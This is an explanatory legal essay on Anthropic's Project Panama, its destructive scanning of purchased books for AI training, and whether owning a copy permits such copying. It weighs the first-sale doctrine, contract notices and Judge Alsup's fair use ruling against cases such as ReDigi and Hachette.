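# Does buying a book permit training AI on it? The dispute after Anthropic's Project Panama

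## What did Anthropic do, and what question did it raise?

In 2024, Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, began a book-scanning project that it called Project Panama internally. Claude is an AI service built on large language models, which are programs that produce text after training on very large amounts of it. Anthropic bought millions of printed books in bulk and had contractors cut them apart, scan the pages and discard the paper. It kept the digital files and trained Claude on part of the text.

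Authors Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic for copyright infringement in August 2024. In June 2025 a federal judge in California ruled that both the scanning and the training were fair use, a defence in US copyright law that permits some copying without the author's consent. The authors did not dispute that Anthropic owned the books it scanned, but they had not given it permission to copy the text. Much of the debate since, including commentary in South Korea's Weekly Kyunghyang, is about whether owning the books made that permission unnecessary.

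The fullest public account of the facts is the *Order on Fair Use*, which Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California signed on 23 June 2025. Anthropic had moved for summary judgment, a request to decide an issue without a trial. On such a motion the judge reads disputed evidence in favour of the other side, so where the evidence was unclear, the account favours the authors who sued Anthropic. The parties settled before any jury heard the case.

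### From shadow libraries to second-hand books

Anthropic paid nothing for its first books. In January or February 2021, within weeks of the company's founding, the cofounder Ben Mann downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 books that he knew other people had assembled from unauthorised copies. In June 2021 he downloaded at least five million more copies from Library Genesis, a shadow library (a website or dataset that offers unauthorised copies of books). In July 2022 Anthropic downloaded at least two million from another shadow library, the Pirate Library Mirror, which duplicated Z-Library, a site the FBI later shut down. When the duplicate became available, a cofounder wrote "Just in time!" and a colleague answered "zlibrary my beloved", according to the court's *Order on Class Certification*.

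The total came to more than seven million copies, but fewer titles, because the collections overlapped. Alsup counted five copies of Bartz's novel *The Herd* and four of Johnson's *The Feather Thief*. He also found that Anthropic could have bought books from the beginning, but it preferred to avoid what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the "legal/practice/business slog".

Anthropic then became convinced that books were the cheapest way to build a first-rate model, because they supplied accurate facts, orderly argument and prose of a kind "an editor would approve of". Alsup noted that the company could have done without books by paying staff writers to produce good examples or by spending more on computing. People at the company also became "not so gung ho" about training on pirated books "for legal reasons", but they kept the pirated files.

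In February 2024 Anthropic hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to obtain "all the books in the world" with as little slog as possible. That spring Turvey sent an email or two to large publishers, asking about licences to train on their books, but let the talks lapse. Alsup thought they might have led to agreements had they continued, since another large technology company soon signed one with a major publisher.

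The team wrote instead to book distributors and retailers about buying printed copies in bulk for a "research library". Tech Brew (2026), summarising later press reports, added that the company had considered buying from libraries, including "chronically underfunded" ones, and from used bookshops such as The Strand. In some retellings, Anthropic did buy from these libraries and bookshops, but Alsup's account mentions only distributors and retailers.

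Anthropic spent what Judge Alsup called "many millions of dollars" on millions of books, many of them used. The more specific figure of "tens of millions of dollars" is compatible with this, but it comes from the press rather than the judge. Novara Media's *AI Firms Are Buying up Old Books, Then Scanning and Destroying Them* takes it from the Washington Post's reporting on the court filings.

Contractors did the work, called destructive scanning. They removed the bindings (with a hydraulic cutting machine, according to Novara Media), trimmed the pages to size, scanned them and threw the paper away. Each book became one PDF file with an image of every page and searchable text. Anthropic also built its own catalogue of the books.

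These files joined the pirated ones in a permanent internal collection. Anthropic planned to "store everything forever", whether or not a book ever proved useful for training, and hundreds of engineers had access. The files in this collection are library copies. To train a model, engineers picked the books they thought best from the collection and duplicated those files; the duplicates are training copies. Anthropic trained two models on different selections of the scanned books. Most of the scanned books were in neither selection at the time, but Anthropic kept their files too.

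### The unsealing of January 2026

Alsup wrote in his June 2025 ruling that Anthropic had bought, cut up and scanned millions of books, but he did not name the project, and much of the evidence behind the ruling remained under seal. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who had taken over the case, unsealed part of that evidence on 15 January 2026 in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Sealing and Other Pending Motions* (2026). She complained of "an epidemic of oversealing" on both sides and gave the lawyers until noon on 21 January to file public versions.

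Martínez-Olguín reviewed the documents passage by passage. She often let Anthropic black out a number but not the unit after it, so readers can see that a sentence concerns millions of books but not how many millions. Detailed prices and volumes for particular sources stayed secret, so there is no exact public total of the books Anthropic bought or the money it spent.

The Washington Post reported on the documents on 27 January, and most later coverage draws on its article. The most widely repeated line came from an internal planning document, which defined Project Panama as an effort to "destructively scan all the books in the world" and continued: "We don't want it to be known that we are working on this." *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on Anthropic’s Plan to Scan Every Book* (Hershberger, 2026) reported Anthropic's own estimate that the world holds about 130 million unique books.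 Literary Hub's *Anthropic didn’t want us to know* quoted a proposal for a scanning contractor to convert between 500,000 and two million books in six months. That range covers one contractor's planned work and does not show how many books Anthropic scanned. It may come from a vendor's proposal whose "Quantity" column Martínez-Olguín had refused to keep hidden.

Anthropic set up the project in 2024, Alsup ruled on it in June 2025, and the planning documents became public in January 2026. Alsup had already seen at least some of them. His ruling cites Exhibit 45 to the authors' reply brief on class certification as its source on how Anthropic's researchers searched the library. Martínez-Olguín's list gives that exhibit's title as "Panama Partnership".

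Some of the coverage confuses this timeline. In August 2026, Euronews' *Project Panama* (2026) and Le360's *Project Panama* (2026) described the filings as "recently" or "newly" unsealed, more than six months after the unsealing, which could suggest that the courts have yet to respond. *This Dutch bookseller thought a request for 3,000 copies* (Sataua, 2026) dated the disclosure of the internal documents to the summer of 2025, which fits the date of the ruling. Frank Landymore of the technology site Futurism distinguished the two events, writing that the lawsuit exposed the scanning in the summer of 2025 and that further documents followed.

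The OECD's *Anthropic's Destructive Book Digitization for AI Training* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, makes a more serious mistake by attributing Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors to the scanning. Bruggeman's *Anthropic is “destructively scanning” millions of books. Should you care?* (2026) correctly explains that the money was for the pirated books. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California approved the settlement in its *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). The OECD entry also describes Anthropic as destroying rare works, which the company denies. A spokesperson told Sataua that the company buys books through regular commercial markets and that none of its programmes acquires or destroys rare or antiquarian books.

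Other companies may be buying books for the same purpose, though the evidence is weaker. According to Sataua, a company called 2077AI emailed the Dutch bookseller Pieter de Vries a list of 3,001 mostly academic titles and asked about shipping to China. The email did not mention AI, and 2077AI did not answer questions about it. ISBNdb, which sells book data, had advertised bulk purchases of up to a million printed books for training language models, but later said it had never launched the service.

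### Copy, copyright and licence

Someone who buys a book owns the copy, meaning the physical object or the file, but not the copyright, which is a set of exclusive rights in the text. The copyright stays with the author or with someone who has acquired it from the author, often a publisher.

Section 106 of the US Copyright Act lists the exclusive rights. For a novel the main ones are:

- the right to reproduce the work, meaning to make copies of it (the reproduction right)
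- the right to prepare derivative works, such as translations, abridgements and films
- the right to distribute copies to the public
- the rights to perform and display the work publicly

A licence is permission from the copyright owner to do something that would otherwise infringe one of these rights. A film studio needs one to adapt a novel. The licence Turvey asked publishers about in 2024 would have allowed Anthropic to copy their books for training.

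Buying a book does not include a licence to copy it. A second-hand dealer could not grant one, because the dealer owns the paper copy but has no rights in the text. Anthropic argued that it did not need a licence, and never claimed that buying the books gave it one. The main question in the dispute is therefore whether it needed one. A buyer needs permission only for acts that are covered by the author's exclusive rights and not excused by a legal exception.

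The exception at issue in the United States is fair use, in section 107 of the Act. A court weighs four factors:

1. **Purpose and character of the use.** The court asks what the copier did with the work, whether the use was commercial, and whether it was transformative, which means that it had a different purpose or character from the original's.
2. **Nature of the work.** Novels and other imaginative works get more protection than factual ones, and unpublished works more than published ones.
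3. **Amount taken.** The court compares how much the copier took with how much the purpose reasonably required.
4. **Effect on the market.** The court asks whether the copying harms the market for the work, or the work's value, including markets that the owner might yet enter.

No single factor decides whether a use is fair. Fair use is a defence, so Anthropic, as the copier, had to prove it before Alsup.

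A court must also decide how many uses a case involves, because it judges each use separately and the same file can be lawful in one use and unlawful in another. Anthropic argued that it had copied the books for a single use, training, and that every earlier step was part of it, so a justification for training would cover those steps too. The authors counted at least two uses, building a general library and training particular models, and they also objected to the change from print to digital. In their view, each step needed its own justification.

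### One used novel, five acts

In a simple example, a company buys a used novel for $8, cuts it up, scans it, keeps the file, and copies the file to train a model. The company has no contract with the author, who still owns the copyright.

1. **Buying the novel.** This touches none of the author's rights. Selling a book is a form of distribution, but section 109(a) of the Act lets the owner of a lawfully made copy sell it without the copyright owner's consent. The author receives nothing from the $8.
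2. **Cutting it up.** This touches none of them either. The company is destroying its own paper, and it has not reproduced a word.
3. **Scanning the pages.** This touches the reproduction right, because the scanner makes a new copy of the whole novel. Throwing the paper away afterwards brings the number of copies back to one, which may help the company to show fair use, but it has still made a copy.
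4. **Keeping the file.** Section 106 gives the author no right to stop someone from merely keeping a copy. If the company sent the file to outsiders, it would touch the distribution right. What it keeps the file for can still matter to fair use, because a court may treat a permanent library as a use in itself.
5. **Copying the file to train a model.** This touches the reproduction right again, and many times over. Anthropic's engineers made a working copy of each chosen book, then a cleaned copy without page numbers and headers, then a copy in which numbers stood for fragments of words, which the training process duplicated repeatedly. The authors argued that the finished model held a further, compressed copy, and Alsup assumed for the purposes of the ruling that they were right. Anthropic conceded that it could not practicably estimate how many copies all this added up to.

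The right to prepare derivative works is missing from the list because Bartz, Graeber and Johnson told the court that their claims rested on reproduction alone. Another author might argue that a trained model is a derivative work, and Alsup's ruling does not settle that.

So the company needs a legal justification for the scan and another, possibly different, for the training copies. If it had downloaded the novel from LibGen, it would also have needed one for the download, because downloading makes a copy and the company would not have had a lawful copy to start from. Buying the book for $8 avoids that problem but does not include permission for any later copying.

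## What does the buyer of a printed book own?

The first-sale doctrine let the dealer sell the $8 novel without the author's consent. This American rule, which came from a dispute over an eleven-cent discount, also lets the owner of a lawfully made copy lend or destroy it. Lawyers outside the United States call the same idea exhaustion, because the first sale uses up the copyright owner's control over where that copy goes next.

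### A price printed in a novel

In 1904 the Bobbs-Merrill Company obtained the copyright in the novel *The Castaway*. Below the copyright notice it printed a second notice, which set the retail price at $1 and warned dealers that "a sale at a less price will be treated as an infringement". The New York department store R. H. Macy & Company, run by Isidor and Nathan Straus, knew about the notice but sold the book for 89 cents. Macy's had bought nine-tenths of its copies from wholesalers, at about 40 per cent below the retail price, and the rest at full price.

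The publisher based its claim on the copyright statute, not on a breach of contract by Macy's. The statute then gave a copyright owner the "sole right" of "vending" a book as well as printing it. The publisher's lawyers argued that the copyright owner could sell as much of that right as it liked with each copy and keep the rest, including control over the price of later sales.

The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Bobbs-Merrill v. Straus* (1908). The Court reasoned that the publisher had already used its right to vend when it sold the copies at a price that satisfied it. The statute's main purpose was to secure the right to multiply copies, and the right to vend served to make that right effective. Control over every later retail sale would have been an additional right, which Congress had not granted. Justice Day wrote that the purchaser of a book "may sell it again, although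 he could not publish a new edition of it".

Congress put the rule into the Copyright Act the following year. The current version, section 109(a) of the U.S. Code's *Title 17* (2021), entitles the owner of a lawfully made copy to "sell or otherwise dispose of the possession of that copy" without the copyright owner's authority. It applies "notwithstanding the provisions of section 106(3)", which covers the distribution right. Section 109(a) does not mention the reproduction right in section 106(1).

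A House committee explained in a report on the Act that an owner may give a copy away or destroy it, and that a library may lend its books on any conditions it likes. It also said that owning a copy does not entitle anyone to reproduce the work or perform it in public. So section 109(a) covers selling the $8 novel and cutting it up, but not scanning it.

The doctrine applies only if the person relying on it owns the copy and the copy was lawfully made. It therefore doesn't allow someone to sell a book they have rented or borrowed, and it doesn't cover pirated copies, however many times they have changed hands. The committee thought that a defendant should have to prove that a copy was lawfully made, because the defendant is the one who knows where it came from.

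### Books printed abroad

The words "lawfully made under this title" left it unclear whether the doctrine covered books printed in other countries. The question reached the Supreme Court in a case against Supap Kirtsaeng, a Thai mathematics student in the United States. His friends and family bought English-language textbooks in Thailand, where they were cheap, and posted them to him to sell. The publisher, John Wiley & Sons, had authorised these editions for sale only in Europe, Asia, Africa and the Middle East, and had printed a notice in them saying it was illegal to export them elsewhere. Wiley sued, and a jury awarded it $600,000, or $75,000 for each of eight titles.

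In *Kirtsaeng v. John Wiley & Sons, Inc.* (2013), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for Kirtsaeng. Justice Breyer read "under this title" to mean "in accordance with" the Copyright Act, wherever the book was printed. He also worried that if the phrase covered only books printed in the United States, American libraries might need permission to lend their books published abroad, of which they held at least 200 million. A tourist who brought home a dozen books from a Paris bookshop for friends might have infringed copyright.

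Justice Ginsburg, in dissent, called these fears "largely imaginary". She pointed to section 602(a)(1), which prohibits importing copies acquired abroad unless the copyright owner permits it, and argued that the majority's reading left the section with almost no effect. In her view, Congress had meant to protect publishers who charge different prices in different countries.

Her reading of section 602 is quite persuasive, but the majority's reading is the law. A company that wants millions of books can therefore buy foreign editions wherever they are cheapest and import them into the United States.

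Judge Alsup also applied *Kirtsaeng* to pricing. He accepted that Bartz, Graeber and Johnson might have liked to charge Anthropic more for digital copies than for printed ones, but quoted a passage in which the court denied that copyright includes "a right to divide markets". *Kirtsaeng* involved moving existing books from one country to another, while Anthropic made new digital copies of printed ones. The case therefore supports Alsup's point about prices but could not justify the copying, for which he relied on fair use.

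### Buying a book without paying its author

Authors usually earn a royalty when a new copy of their book is sold, but nothing when the buyer resells it. As Alsup observed, section 109(a) allowed Anthropic to buy used books "without having to pay Authors at all".

This makes "Anthropic paid for the books" a weaker reply to the authors than it sounds, since much of the money went to second-hand dealers. But someone had already paid for each used copy when it was new, at a price the publisher accepted knowing that the buyer could resell it. Section 109(a) doesn't distinguish between buying new and buying used, so both copies are equally lawful.

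Publishers also cannot stop second-hand dealers from selling books to a company whose plans they dislike, even if they refuse to sell to it themselves or ask for a higher price. In ordinary resale, the seller gives up the book, so each copy serves one owner at a time and a popular title still has to sell many copies. But a company needs to scan only one used copy to use the text for as many models as it likes, provided that the copying is lawful.

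### "I bought it, so I may do what I like with it"

This popular argument is very nearly right about the physical book. The owner of a paperback may read it a hundred times, write in the margins, lend it, sell it or burn it. Section 109(c) even allows the owner to display it publicly. The argument fails for uses of the text that the Act reserves to the author, such as photocopying the whole book for friends or staging a public performance of it, because buying a copy does not license them.

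People who apply the argument to AI often compare training with reading. A person can read a printed book without copying it, so readers have never needed a copyright exception. Training a model on the book involves copying it many times. There may be good reasons to treat the two alike, but they have to come from fair use, not from owning the book. Alsup held that Anthropic had bought its books "fair and square" and could keep them "for all the ordinary uses", then examined separately whether changing their format was fair use.

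Some legal scholars think ownership should count for more. In *Digital Exhaustion*, Perzanowski and Schultz (2011) argued that section 109(a) is only one part of an older, judge-made principle called exhaustion. They found that courts had allowed owners to repair, renew, adapt and preserve their copies as well as resell them. If Congress codified one part of the principle without abolishing the rest, courts can still apply the rest and develop it for digital works. *Copyright, Exhaustion, and the Role of Libraries in the Ecosystem of Knowledge* (2016) makes a similar case and adds that courts have at times applied exhaustion beyond the distribution right.

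In *Copyright Exhaustion and the Personal Use Dilemma*, Perzanowski and Schultz (2012) considered people who copy works for their own use. They pointed out that judges in these cases are often swayed by the fact that the defendant bought a copy. But judges have to fit that intuition into doctrines designed for other questions, so they apply it "inconsistently and awkwardly". Perzanowski and Schultz would ask directly what the owner of a copy may do with it.

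The Copyright Act gives some support to the idea that owning a copy can carry a limited right to reproduce the work. Section 117 allows the owner of a copy of a computer program to make the further copies needed to run it. The obvious reply is that Congress had to pass a special provision to grant that right, and the Act has no equivalent for books.

Alsup's decision on the scanning fits Perzanowski and Schultz's description fairly well. In finding fair use, he relied heavily on the facts that Anthropic had bought each book and replaced it with a single file. Under Perzanowski and Schultz's approach, a court might reach the same result more directly by treating the scan as a way of preserving or renewing something Anthropic owned. The training copies are much harder to defend on this basis. Even a generous doctrine of exhaustion would not let the owner of a video game copy it for all her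 friends, and making countless further copies of a book to build a commercial product goes beyond continuing to use it in a more convenient form.

An important case also went against the wider view. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York and two neighbouring states, ruled against ReDigi, a service for reselling digital music files, and treated section 109(a) as having narrowed the older principle. Perzanowski thinks the court misread the history. He may be right, but a company that scanned books today relying only on its ownership of them would be taking a considerable risk.

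### "No AI training" on the copyright page

Some new books carry a notice meant to limit what the buyer can do. Around the turn of 2025, Brown, Lamb and Byl examined the copyright pages of popular fiction on Amazon's Canadian site for *Don't train your model on my novel*. Among books published since January 2024, 29 of 187 bestsellers and 13 of 77 new releases had a notice refusing AI training. Such notices were about equally common in self-published and traditionally published books.

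The wording varies a good deal. Mila Finelli's *Empire of Temptation* forbids using the book "to train AI". Jagger Cole's *Emperor of Lust* describes unauthorised training as "illegal and a violation of US copyright law". That was an open question when the book came out, and Alsup has since ruled that Anthropic's training did not violate copyright law. Gizmodo's *Penguin Adds a Do-Not-Scrape-for-AI Page to Its Books* reports that Penguin Random House, the world's largest publisher, decided to add a prohibition to all its books.

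A "no AI training" notice differs from the notice in *Bobbs-Merrill*. Macy's knew about the notice in *The Castaway* and still won, because the publisher was trying to control resale and no longer had any right to do so. A "no AI training" notice concerns copying, and the author's exclusive right to copy survives every sale. But the notice adds nothing to that right. If training on a book is not fair use, it infringes copyright whether or not the author has objected in print. If it is fair use, the company does not need the author's permission. Wiley's textbook notice reflected this by prohibiting reproduction "except as permitted under Sections 107 or 108", since section 107 is the fair use provision.

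Brown and colleagues likewise conclude that the statements probably have no more legal effect than a plain copyright notice. A plain notice makes it harder for an infringer to plead innocence in court, but it needs only the copyright symbol, the year and the owner's name. Even supporters of the new wording half admit it is redundant. Anna Ganley, chief executive of the Society of Authors in Britain, welcomed Penguin Random House's change but told The Bookseller (*Penguin Random House underscores copyright protection in AI rebuff*) that "even the most basic notice covers all uses".

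The other possibility is that the notice creates a contract. But a contract needs agreement, and a buyer does not agree to a sentence on a copyright page merely by owning the book. The closest case is *UMG Recordings v. Augusto* (2011), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, whose decisions bound Alsup. The record company UMG had posted free promotional CDs to music critics and radio programmers. It labelled most of them as its property and wrote that "acceptance" meant agreeing to a licence that barred resale. Troy Augusto sold such discs on eBay and said he had found them in thrift shops and second-hand stores.

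The court ruled for Augusto. UMG had not shown that anyone agreed to its terms, and it could not treat silence as acceptance. It had also given up control of the discs, which it did not number or track. The critics therefore owned the discs and could pass them on, even though they had paid nothing.

The parallel with books is good but imperfect. The judges relied partly on a statute that lets people treat unordered goods as gifts, and they contrasted the critics with software customers who order and pay for a product. Someone who buys a novel has also ordered and paid for it. But an ordinary bookshop does not ask customers to accept the copyright page before they pay, and a company that buys from a second-hand dealer does not deal with the publisher.

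The notices may have some influence outside court. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, hopes they will deter AI companies that have voluntarily promised to respect authors' refusals, and help in Europe, where the law gives such refusals a formal role. Brown and colleagues are sceptical of these promises, which they say companies have generally not kept.

### A signed promise

A publisher could protect itself better by selling directly to the AI company. Suppose it sells 10,000 novels under a signed agreement that the company will not scan them. According to the House committee's report on section 109, a seller can enforce such conditions against the buyer under contract law, but cannot sue for copyright infringement merely because the buyer has resold the books in breach of them.

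A contract term appeals to the publisher mainly because fair use is a defence to copyright infringement and does not by itself excuse a breach of contract. The company would need another argument, such as that federal copyright law overrides the term. But contract damages normally cover only the loss the breach caused, which would be hard to prove for a single scan. In a copyright case, the owner can often ask for statutory damages, which are set per work and require no proof of loss. Kirtsaeng was ordered to pay statutory damages before he won in the Supreme Court.

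A contract also binds only the people who made it. If the company resold its 10,000 novels to a dealer, the dealer would not be bound by the promise. Contracts are therefore a poor way to control books already in circulation, and of no use for the used books that Anthropic bought.

### Why an e-book may come with fewer rights

These limits on the seller's power apply only if the buyer owns the copy. Software companies found a way to avoid transferring ownership, and the standard example is the Ninth Circuit's *Vernor v. Autodesk, Inc.* (2010).

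Autodesk makes AutoCAD, a design program for architects and engineers. It supplied the program on discs under an agreement that Autodesk kept title to every copy and customers could not transfer theirs without its consent. One customer, Cardwell/Thomas & Associates, upgraded to a newer version for $495 a copy, when a new licence cost $3,750, and was supposed to destroy its old discs in return. Instead, it sold some of them to Timothy Vernor at an office sale, with the activation codes written on the box, and he put them on eBay.

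The court held that a software user is a licensee rather than an owner when the copyright owner specifies that it is granting a licence, significantly restricts the user's ability to transfer the software, and imposes notable restrictions on its use. Autodesk's agreement met all three conditions. Cardwell/Thomas had therefore never owned its discs and could not pass ownership to Vernor. His sales infringed the distribution right even though he had not agreed to Autodesk's terms. His customers also infringed when they installed the program, because installing it makes a copy and section 117 excuses that copy only for owners.

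Macy's knew about the publisher's condition and was free to ignore it, while Vernor had accepted no condition and still lost. The outcomes differed because Bobbs-Merrill had sold its books outright, whereas Autodesk had licensed its discs. The Supreme Court noted that the Bobbs-Merrill case involved no licence agreement. The Ninth Circuit explained that if Autodesk had sold its discs outright, the resale would have been only a breach of contract.

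The American Library Association warned the court that book publishers might copy the software industry's licensing practices. The association and eBay argued that resale often makes works available at lower prices, and keeps them available after their publishers stop selling them. Autodesk replied that licences allow cheaper versions for students and schools. The judges called these "serious contentions on both sides", but considered themselves bound by earlier decisions and left any change to Congress.

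The warning has mostly not come true for printed books, which shops still sell outright. For digital files, the National Law Review, commenting on an earlier stage of the *Augusto* case, said that online "purchases" are often really licences. The customer can keep the file and use it without limit, but cannot freely copy it or pass it on. If an e-book comes on such terms, a court that extended *Vernor*'s software test to e-books would probably treat the customer as having permission to read the file, not as owning a copy. *Copyright, Exhaustion, and the Role of Libraries in the Ecosystem of Knowledge* disputes that sellers can escape exhaustion by calling a sale a licence, and the Ninth Circuit itself has said that the label alone is not enough.

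The difference could matter to an AI company. If it buys a paperback, it owns a lawful copy, has usually promised the publisher nothing, and has to defend only its own copying. A company that buys a licensed e-book may have agreed not to copy the file or use it for training, so the publisher might be able to sue for breach of contract even if fair use defeats a copyright claim. This may be one reason Anthropic chose printed books when many of the same titles were on sale as files.

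## May the buyer scan the book and keep the file?

Section 109(a) lets a company cut up a book it has bought, but scanning the book makes a new copy of the whole text, which needs its own justification. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge Alsup held that Anthropic's scans were fair use, mainly because Anthropic had bought each printed book, destroyed the paper, and kept the file inside the company.

### A narrower reason than Anthropic wanted

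Bartz, Graeber and Johnson objected to Anthropic converting the printed books into searchable files. They did not claim that it had failed to pay for the books. Anthropic answered that the scanning was excused for the same reasons as the training.

Judge Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected that answer but still ruled for Anthropic on the scanning. He held that converting a printed book into a file to save space and make it searchable was "transformative for that reason alone", whether or not Anthropic later trained a model on it. He said the law should treat the file "just as if" Anthropic had put the paper book in its library.

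This reasoning also covers books that Anthropic scanned but never used for training. It does not cover the seven million pirated copies, because Anthropic had no purchased copies to convert when it downloaded them. The purchase mattered at this stage because it gave Anthropic the right to keep a copy, and fair use let the company change the form of that copy.

### The four factors

Alsup thought the "purpose and character" factor strongly favoured Anthropic. A file takes up less room than a paperback and lets the owner search for a name, but these advantages are not part of what the author created. Alsup described them as properties of the "frame around the work" or as information about it.

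He then considered whether the scan infringed the author's exclusive rights. He thought it was not a derivative work, because it added no original material and removed none. It did not involve the distribution right, because Anthropic gave the file to nobody outside the company. He addressed the reproduction right by pointing to the "unusual situation" in which one copy had entirely replaced another.

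Alsup assumed that Anthropic, as a business, had profited from the change in format. But he thought that commercial use counts against a copier mainly when it exploits something the Copyright Act reserves to the copyright owner, and he found no such exploitation here. This reasoning is a little circular, because the Act does reserve reproduction to the owner, which is why Anthropic needed fair use. Alsup could say that the scan took nothing from the authors only because the paper copy had been destroyed.

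The **nature of the work** factor slightly favoured the authors. Their books were published, but all contained creative expression, and Alsup accepted that Anthropic had chosen them for that expression.

The amount-taken factor favoured Anthropic, although copying an entire work usually counts against the copier. Anthropic's purpose was to keep the whole book in another form, which required copying all of it, and it made no surplus copy.

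Alsup treated the effect on the market as a neutral factor. He assumed that Anthropic would otherwise have bought digital copies from the authors, but held that copyright did not entitle them to those sales. The authors also argued that a file can leak more easily than a paper book. Alsup found no sign that Anthropic intended to redistribute its files or could not protect them from outsiders, and he noted that the authors could still sue over any further copies. The U.S. Copyright Office's case summary, *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), describes the factor as neutral "absent any further dissemination of the works".

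Alsup was less reassuring about security when he compared Anthropic with the university libraries that had worked with Google. He wrote that Anthropic's library copies "lacked internal controls limiting access and use". He was discussing the pirated files, but the scanned ones were in the same library.

### Microfilm, video recorders and shared music

The best precedent for copying to save space is a remark in a case that the copier lost. Publishers sued the oil company Texaco, which employed 400 to 500 researchers, for photocopying articles from scientific journals. To keep the trial manageable, the two sides picked one researcher at random, the chemical engineer Donald Chickering, and examined eight articles in his files from the *Journal of Catalysis*. The appeal decision, *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco Inc* (Newman, 1994), recorded that Chickering had never used five of them.

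Texaco argued that photocopies were more useful to a scientist than the originals. Chickering, one of its scientists, could write on them, expose them to chemicals in the laboratory, or take home a few pages instead of a 200-page issue. The trial judge, Pierre Leval of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, saw "some merit" in this. He wrote in *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco Inc* (1992) that copying a text onto plastic for use in the wet, onto metal to resist heat, or onto microfilm to save space "might be a persuasive transformative use". But Texaco had only three subscriptions to the journal for hundreds of scientists, and it photocopied mainly to give them copies of their own. Texaco lost at trial and on appeal.

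Alsup used the microfilm remark to show that saving space can be transformative. The remark supports him, but Leval was describing a hypothetical case and said only "might". The appeals court likewise said only that reducing bulk might have won Texaco the first factor if that had been the dominant purpose of the copying.

The facts of *Texaco* are also less helpful to Anthropic than the remark. Texaco's photocopies stayed inside the company too, but it still lost because they allowed a few purchases to serve many people. Anthropic replaced each paperback with one file, but hundreds of its engineers had access to the library, while a paperback can be in only one place at a time. Alsup counted the copies without considering how many people could use them.

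Alsup cited *Sony v. Universal City Studios* (1984) to support the point that an owner may copy for convenience. The Supreme Court there allowed people to record television programmes at home on a Betamax machine and watch them later. Alsup emphasised that the Court did not expect most of them to distribute their recordings. But they were also private viewers with no commercial purpose, and the broadcasters had invited them to watch the programmes for free.

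In his *Texaco* opinion, Leval read *Sony* as excusing untransformative copying because it was non-commercial. He thought copiers had generally won the first factor either by transforming the work or by having a non-commercial and socially accepted purpose. Anthropic is a commercial company, so on this account its scans would have to be transformative. The Second Circuit has since read *Sony* more generously, suggesting that technology can serve a transformative purpose by delivering a work more efficiently to someone already entitled to it, provided that this doesn't unreasonably encroach on the owner's commercial interests.

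Alsup cited the Google Books litigation, in which Google scanned library books to help people find information about them, to support his point about searchability. He used *A&M Records v. Napster* (2001) to show the limit of his reasoning. Napster ran a file-sharing service and defended some of its users' copying as "space-shifting", or moving music they already owned to another place. The Ninth Circuit rejected this defense because the service multiplied copies and shared them with outsiders. Alsup contrasted the "millions" of extra copies on Napster with Anthropic's scanning, which left the number of copies unchanged.

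### When deleting the original did not help

The Authors Guild's *Mixed Decision in Anthropic AI Case* objects that Alsup overlooked two Second Circuit decisions, *Capitol Records v. ReDigi* (2018) and *Hachette v. Internet Archive* (2024), which in its view firmly establish that a format change is not transformative. His order cites neither. They did not bind him, because California is in the Ninth Circuit, but they are the most obvious authorities against him, and he would have done well to address them.

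ReDigi's customers resold songs they had bought from Apple's iTunes store. ReDigi's software split a song into small blocks, copied them one by one to its server, and deleted each block from the seller's computer along the way, so the complete song was never in two places at once. ReDigi compared this to a train that leaves one station and arrives at another.

The Second Circuit held that the song on the server was still a new copy, and so was any copy the buyer downloaded. The court found no basis in the statute for excusing a new copy because of the "counterbalancing destruction" of the old one.

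This is a good answer to the argument that Anthropic made no copy because it threw the paper away. Alsup comes close to making that argument when he discusses the reproduction right, but his ruling doesn't depend on it because he also held that the copying was fair use.

ReDigi also lost on fair use, but for reasons that mostly do not apply to Anthropic. It ran a market where customers resold songs in competition with the record companies' own sales, and a used music file, unlike a used book, does not wear out. Sellers could also keep a duplicate on a device that ReDigi's software did not check.

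The judges added in a footnote that copying a song to the server only to store a customer's own music would probably be fair use, as the recording was in *Sony*. Anthropic's scanning resembles such storage much more than resale. *ReDigi* therefore helps Anthropic's opponents less than the Authors Guild suggests, and the footnote arguably helps Anthropic.

### When owning the paper did not help

*Hachette* is harder to reconcile with Alsup's ruling. Internet Archive, a non-profit digital library, scanned printed books and lent the scans online for free. Except for a period in 2020, it tried to lend each scan to only as many readers at a time as there were paper copies. At first it counted only its own copies, but it later included those held by partner libraries. It kept the originals of its own scans in shipping containers, out of circulation.

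Four publishers sued the Internet Archive for lending scans of 127 books. In *Hachette Book Group, Inc. v. Internet Archive* (2024), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit accepted that the lending was non-commercial but decided all four fair use factors for the publishers. It said the scans served "the same exact purpose as the originals", which was to let people read the books. Lending only as many scans as there were paper copies did not change the result.

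The obvious and strong distinction from *Hachette* is that Anthropic lent its scans to nobody. Internet Archive had 5.9 million users, who borrowed about 70,000 books a day, and it promoted the service to libraries with the line "You Don't Have to Buy it Again!" The Second Circuit also framed its question as whether an organisation may scan whole books *and* distribute them, and it distinguished Google's scanning because Google had not revealed its complete copies to the public. So *Hachette* does not require a court to find that Anthropic's private library infringed copyright.

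The distinction fits the judges' reasoning less well. They wrote that changing a work's medium is a derivative use, not a transformative one, and that digitising a book changes only the physical object that holds the text. They did not limit either statement to distributed scans. To support the second statement, they quoted the *Texaco* appeal decision, which Alsup cited for nearly the opposite conclusion.

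The Second Circuit counted the publishers' lost e-book licence fees as market harm, while Alsup assumed that the authors had lost digital sales but gave the loss no weight. Anthropic, like the Internet Archive, had avoided buying digital copies of books it already owned in print.

A judge in New York could still excuse a private scan by relying on the footnote in *ReDigi* and the generous reading of *Sony*. But the judge could not easily adopt Alsup's statement that changing a book's format is transformative in itself. If the scan were not transformative, Anthropic's commercial purpose would count for more, and the result would be much less certain.

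### If the company keeps the paper

If the company scanned the $8 novel without cutting it and put it back on the shelf, it would have two copies after paying for one. Alsup did not have to decide such a case, and his order contains support for either answer.

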